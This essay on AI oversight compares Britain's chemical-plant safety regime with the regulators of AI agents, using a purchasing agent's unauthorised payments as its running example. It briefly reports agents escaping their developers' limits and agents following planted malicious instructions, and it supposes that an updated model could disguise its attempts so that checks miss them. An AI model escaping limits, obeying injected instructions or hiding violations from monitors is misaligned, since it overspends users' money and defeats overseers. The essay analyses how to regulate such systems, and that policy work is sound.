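Suppose a regulator sets the limit at 20 unauthorised payments a year, and by October an AI purchasing agent has made 25. Somebody outside the company has to find out, understand why it happened, and be able to make the right company fix it. A single set of British rules provides for all of this at chemical plants, but for AI agents the necessary powers and knowledge are split among bodies that often have only one of the two.

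### How the law reaches a chemical plant

Under Britain's major-hazard rules (COMAH), the duty-holder for each site is its operator, the company in control of it. NetRegs' *COMAH regulated site responsibilities* explains that the operator must notify the authorities about the site and tell them immediately if the information changes significantly. The operator still has these duties if another company made the valves.

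Operators of "upper-tier" sites, which hold the largest quantities of dangerous substances, must also submit a safety report showing how a major accident could happen and what they do to prevent one. Under *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, the authority must tell the operator its conclusions within a reasonable time or, if necessary, prohibit the site from operating. The operator writes the report because it knows the plant best, and the authority, which doesn't profit from the plant, judges it.

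Those judges need to understand the plant. HSE's *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators* describes the manual that assessors from HSE and its partner agencies follow, so an operator can find out what the assessors will look for.

Operators must also report accidents, which gives inspectors evidence that doesn't depend on the safety report. Small failures can be as informative as large ones. At Buncefield, an oil depot north of London, the gauge on a petrol tank stuck 14 times in just over three months before the tank overflowed in December 2005. The resulting explosion injured more than 40 people. Major-hazard rules already applied to the depot, so having the right institutions doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the evidence.

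According to HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*, the authority must inspect sites and must prohibit operation if the measures against major accidents are seriously deficient. It may also prohibit operation if the operator hasn't submitted a required report. It can close only part of a site, and its notice must give reasons. The authority recovers its costs from operators, but an operator can't choose its inspectors, end an inspection or edit the findings.

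A regulator with the same powers over purchasing agents could suspend recurring charges, which cause most of the unauthorised payments, and still let the agents buy printer paper.

### The bodies that exist in December 2026

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers over AI developers. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, get access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, and require providers to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

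The office has few people for this work. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the office had 145 staff in six teams. Touzet, who wants the office to use its powers early, put the number working on enforcement at about 35. Forkast, a news site, reports that new hires will bring the total staff to about 165. The research group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

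Lawfare also points out that these powers cover providers of general-purpose models but not deployers of high-risk systems. The AI Office could use them to question the developer of the model behind the purchasing agent, but not the company that gave the agent a payment card. Under the duties for high-risk systems, providers largely judge for themselves what risk is acceptable. Those duties now start in December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

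The British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023 as a research body without statutory powers. By the end of 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models, but it tests models by agreement with their developers, who can lawfully ignore its findings.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards institute NIST, also relies on voluntary agreements. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them. Businesses can use this finding to choose a model, but the center can't order a developer to fix one. NIST is helping two security agencies build a classified benchmark for the most capable models, according to Tom's Hardware, but the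 director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the government's review covers.

Sector regulators can act against the company that deploys an AI system. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which has about 5,000 staff, can restrict what a financial firm does, and at banks a named senior manager is responsible for each main area of the business. In 2025 the FCA said it had no plans for new rules on AI because its existing ones applied. Under those rules, a bank must generally refund unauthorised payments by the end of the next working day. However, a bank might argue that a customer who gave an AI agent her card had authorised whatever it bought, and the FCA may have no authority over a shopping company that isn't a financial firm.

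The medicines regulator, the MHRA, can stop a company from supplying an unsafe medical device, including software. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents. These rules would cover the prescription agent only if its purpose made it a medical device. HSE inspectors can stop any work activity that risks serious injury. They could therefore act against an agent that controlled warehouse machinery dangerously, but not against one that wasted a customer's money.

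| Body | Who must answer its questions | Can it stop an unsafe activity? |
|---|---|---|
| COMAH authorities | Operators of hazardous sites | Yes, at all or part of a site |
| EU AI Office | Providers of general-purpose models | Yes, by restricting or recalling a model |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Nobody; developers cooperate by agreement | No |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | Nobody; developers cooperate by agreement | No |
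| FCA | Financial firms | Yes, within those firms |
| MHRA | Makers of medical devices | Yes, for medical devices |
| HSE | Employers | Yes, if it risks serious injury |

Accident data are missing almost everywhere outside medicine. After several AI agents escaped the limits their developers had set, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI said that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient". Arnold wants mandatory incident reporting and a power to investigate serious incidents. Without both, a regulator would learn about the purchasing agent's 25 payments only if the company reported them.

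### Two models withdrawn by letter

The American government showed in June 2026 that it could stop an AI model without a law written for that purpose. President Trump had just signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, the order calls for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to certain models 30 days before release. The order disclaims any intention to create "governmental licensing".

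On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Cody, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get similar capabilities elsewhere.

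An unnamed senior official gave the public the government's explanation, complaining that Anthropic had responded recklessly to concerns about the model's vulnerabilities and so damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department, discusses the "unprecedented" use of export controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026).

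Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* offers another explanation, that the administration was punishing Anthropic for insisting on safeguards in the military use of its models. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because the government had published no standard to compare its decision with. COMAH requires inspectors to give reasons. If they closed a chemical plant whose owner had quarrelled with a minister, the owner could at least dispute the claims about the plant in the notice.

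The Commerce Department could have published the standard it applied, the general type of failure and the conditions for restoring the models without explaining how to exploit any vulnerability. Secrecy has some justification, since a detailed account of a vulnerability could help attackers and a government may need to act before it has finished its analysis. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments.

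The framework is also secret. De Mooy (2026) notes that the order doesn't require the NSA-led group to disclose how it assesses models. The framework was due in early August, but in October Conner (2026) was still asking, in *The Many Open Questions*, which models it covered and who was allowed to read it. Without seeing a limit, a company can't plan to meet it and a customer can't object to it.

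Critics on the left and the right call the result licensing in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, cites the Anthropic case and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which apparently went only to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing through the order without statutory authority. Export law gave the government another way to get a similar result.

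June may not have been an exception. In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). But export controls are a poor way to enforce a violation budget. If the purchasing agent made 25 unauthorised payments instead of 20, withdrawing the underlying model would also cut off every hospital, school and software firm that used it. A threat that drastic isn't credible for small breaches, so a company could safely ignore it until the breach was enormous.

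### METR inside Anthropic

Between August and October, METR, a non-profit AI evaluator, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its review had almost the opposite weakness. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees.

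*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the terms METR worked under. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Anthropic decided which evidence METR could publish, though METR controlled its own methods and conclusions.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended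 on them, but readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", in words that Brinsa quotes.

The access did reveal information that outsiders could not have found. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

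METR (2026) had also found in May that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and vague questions. This public disagreement is some evidence that METR's reviewers are independent of Anthropic.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that embedded evaluators are still not independent enough, that there are too few of them, and that Anthropic can withdraw their access whenever it likes. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

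Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for this arrangement on the grounds that some safety information would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. It says outsiders with deep access should read that information and publish their reasoned conclusions. Chemical companies can also ask the authorities to keep parts of a safety report from the public, but the inspector who reads those parts can close the plant, whereas METR could only publish its opinion.

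An opinion can still have some effect. Five days after METR's two November publications, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who thinks the review was worth the redactions, also wants Congress, which has legal power over the company, to subpoena the full evidence (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026)).

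Anthropic's reason for redacting would be much weaker for a violation budget. A competitor learns little from a count of unauthorised payments about how to train a better model. A regulator could reasonably let a developer hide its training methods while requiring it to publish its violation rates, how it measured them and how many violations its monitors missed.

### Dividing twenty payments among three parties

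An inspector who confirmed the 25 unauthorised payments would still have to decide who broke the rule. The developer trained a model that sometimes misreads free trials. The purchasing company, as deployer, gave it a payment card with no spending cap. The user told it to get "whatever the office needs" and didn't read the confirmation emails. If any of the three had acted differently, many of the payments would not have happened.

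British law now avoids this problem for self-driving cars by making one company answerable for how each vehicle drives. A similar rule for agents could make the deployer answerable for all 20 payments, as a chemical plant's operator is for the plant. Customers and inspectors would then know whom to approach. But a small deployer can't retrain the model or make a large developer do so, and may not know when the model has changed. It could switch developers, but only if a better model were available.

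The developer may also be able to prevent the violations more cheaply than the deployer. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of accidents should generally fall on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. The purchasing company can prevent 60 unauthorised payments by spending £15,000 on confirmations, or £250 per payment prevented. Suppose 200 similar companies use the same model, and the developer could prevent 60 payments at each of them by spending £600,000 on better training. That would prevent 12,000 payments at a cost of £50 per payment prevented. No single deployer would spend £600,000 on this training, and the developer wouldn't either if the law made deployers responsible for all the violations.

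A regulator could instead divide the count by cause, perhaps allowing 10 payments that result from the model's mistakes, 8 from the deployer's permissions and 2 from users' instructions. Somebody would then have to assign every payment to one cause, although most have several. The developer would blame the deployer for not setting a spending cap, the deployer would blame the model, and establishing who was responsible for a £500 loss could cost more than the loss itself.

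It is easier to give each company a rate that it can measure. If the agent handles n tasks a year, the model attempts an unauthorised payment in a fraction a of them, and the deployer's checks miss a fraction m of those attempts, the number that get through is:

n × a × m

With 1,000,000 tasks, the regulator could require the developer to keep a below 1 in 10,000 and the deployer to keep m below 1 in 5. Together, they would then meet the limit of 20:

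| Model attempts | Deployer's checks miss | Unauthorised payments a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 tasks | All of them (no checks) | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 tasks | 1 in 5 | 20 |
| 1 in 50,000 tasks | All of them (no checks) | 20 |
| 1 in 50,000 tasks | 1 in 5 | 4 |

The two rates aren't fully independent. A new model might make fewer attempts but disguise them better, so that the old checks miss half of them. The companies would therefore have to test the model and the checks together after each update, and the developer would have to notify deployers of the update, much as a COMAH operator reports a significant change. Otherwise an update that doubled the model's attempts could take all 200 deployers from 20 payments a year to 40 at once, even if none of them had changed anything.

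On the table's figures, if the developer improved its model from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000, the deployer could take the benefit by scrapping its checks and still meet the limit. An ALARP duty on each company would require the deployer to keep the checks unless their cost had become grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. British law already imposes overlapping duties of this kind. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 covers employers and, separately, those who design, make or supply equipment for use at work, and none of them can discharge its duty by pointing to somebody else's.

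A fourth possibility is to make the developer and deployer each liable for every loss and let them settle their shares by contract. A customer could then claim from whichever company was easier to find, which helps if the deployer has gone bankrupt. Joint liability works better for compensation than for prevention, though, because each company might assume the other was checking.

Ordinary users should not have a share of the budget. A customer sees only her own orders, so she can't measure a rate, and she may not have understood what she permitted. She might lose a refund if she deliberately disabled a safeguard or lied about what she had authorised. But a business that gives an agent its own permissions and connects it to its own accounts is doing much of the deployer's job, so it should also have the deployer's duty.

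### Old regulators or a new one

Existing regulators could start soonest. The FCA already understands payments and fraud, and the MHRA judges whether software could harm patients. They have legal powers over many of the companies that would deploy agents. They also know how serious a violation is in their field, so they would be less likely than a general AI regulator to treat a wrong dose and a duplicate order of printer paper as equally serious.

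Relying on sector regulators has a weakness, because a single model can power a shopping agent, a prescription agent and a warehouse agent. Three regulators would each have to learn how the model fails, and each might see only a few of the violations caused by a common fault. They might also all lack power over the developer. A new body could collect reports from every sector, notice that the violations began with the same update, and require the developer to correct it.

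A new body would have to recruit, however, and the AI Office shows how hard it is to hire enough staff for the task. Suppose 10,000 companies ran agents and each needed one inspector for two weeks a year. The office's 35 enforcement staff, working 44 weeks a year on nothing else, could inspect 770 companies a year, so it would take them 13 years to visit every company once. Touzet's advice to concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models makes sense for an office of that size, but somebody else would have to inspect the deployers.

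COMAH limits the work by requiring safety reports only from upper-tier sites, and Britain has fewer than a thousand COMAH sites across both tiers. A regulator could similarly ask for a full safety case only from the developers of widely used models and from deployers whose agents can move large sums or endanger lives. Smaller deployers could follow a standard set of precautions, such as spending caps and confirmation of recurring charges, and report their violations.

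COMAH's authorities also combine general and specialist knowledge. HSE and an environment agency act together, with HSE examining the danger to people and the agency examining the danger to rivers and soil. The AI Security Institute could similarly assess the model while the FCA assessed the company using it. But the institute would need a legal right of access to models, since a joint inspection would be worth little if the developer could turn away the institute's inspectors.

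Pessimists think that neither existing nor new regulators could hold an AI company to the number, because most of the people who understand advanced models work for the companies. Good researchers can earn more there, and only the companies have the unreleased models and most of the internal records. Even independent evaluators work with the same few organizations. METR, for example, works with Britain's AI Security Institute, provides technical help to the EU AI Office, and has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If METR misunderstood something, several institutions might repeat the mistake.

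The pessimists have a good argument about catastrophic risks, where even METR's team was not unanimous after 11 weeks with the evidence. Their argument is less convincing for unauthorised payments, which an inspector can check without knowing how to build an AI system. Even METR's criticism in May relied more on understanding surveys than on knowing secret training methods. An auditor who understands payments could find and count many of the violations by comparing a sample of the agent's purchases with customers' instructions, though she would need an AI specialist to explain why they happened.

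### What a trial inspection could settle

A government could test these arguments on one purchasing agent before creating a new regulator. It would ask the company to submit a safety case. Somebody independent would then plant 50 known violations in the records, some caused by the model, some by careless permissions and some by a fault that appeared only after an update. Finally, the government would send in inspectors from the financial regulator and the AI institute, with a legal right to see the logs and question the developer.

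The inspectors would have to find most of the 50 violations, identify which company could prevent each kind, and order a fix that left the rest of the service running. They would also have to publish reasons that a shopkeeper could understand and the company could challenge. If the developer replaces its model every six weeks, the inspectors would have less than six weeks to do all this.

If they succeeded, existing regulators could do the work with technical help, and the case for a new body would be weak. If they found the violations but couldn't make the developer act, legislators would know which power was missing. If they couldn't understand the logs without help from the company's engineers, the pessimists would be right, at least for now, and a government would have to rely on safeguards that an outsider can easily check, such as spending caps. In Europe, the AI Office's first contested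 cases will be a less controlled test of whether it can obtain records that a developer wants to withhold, order a specific change and explain its decision publicly.
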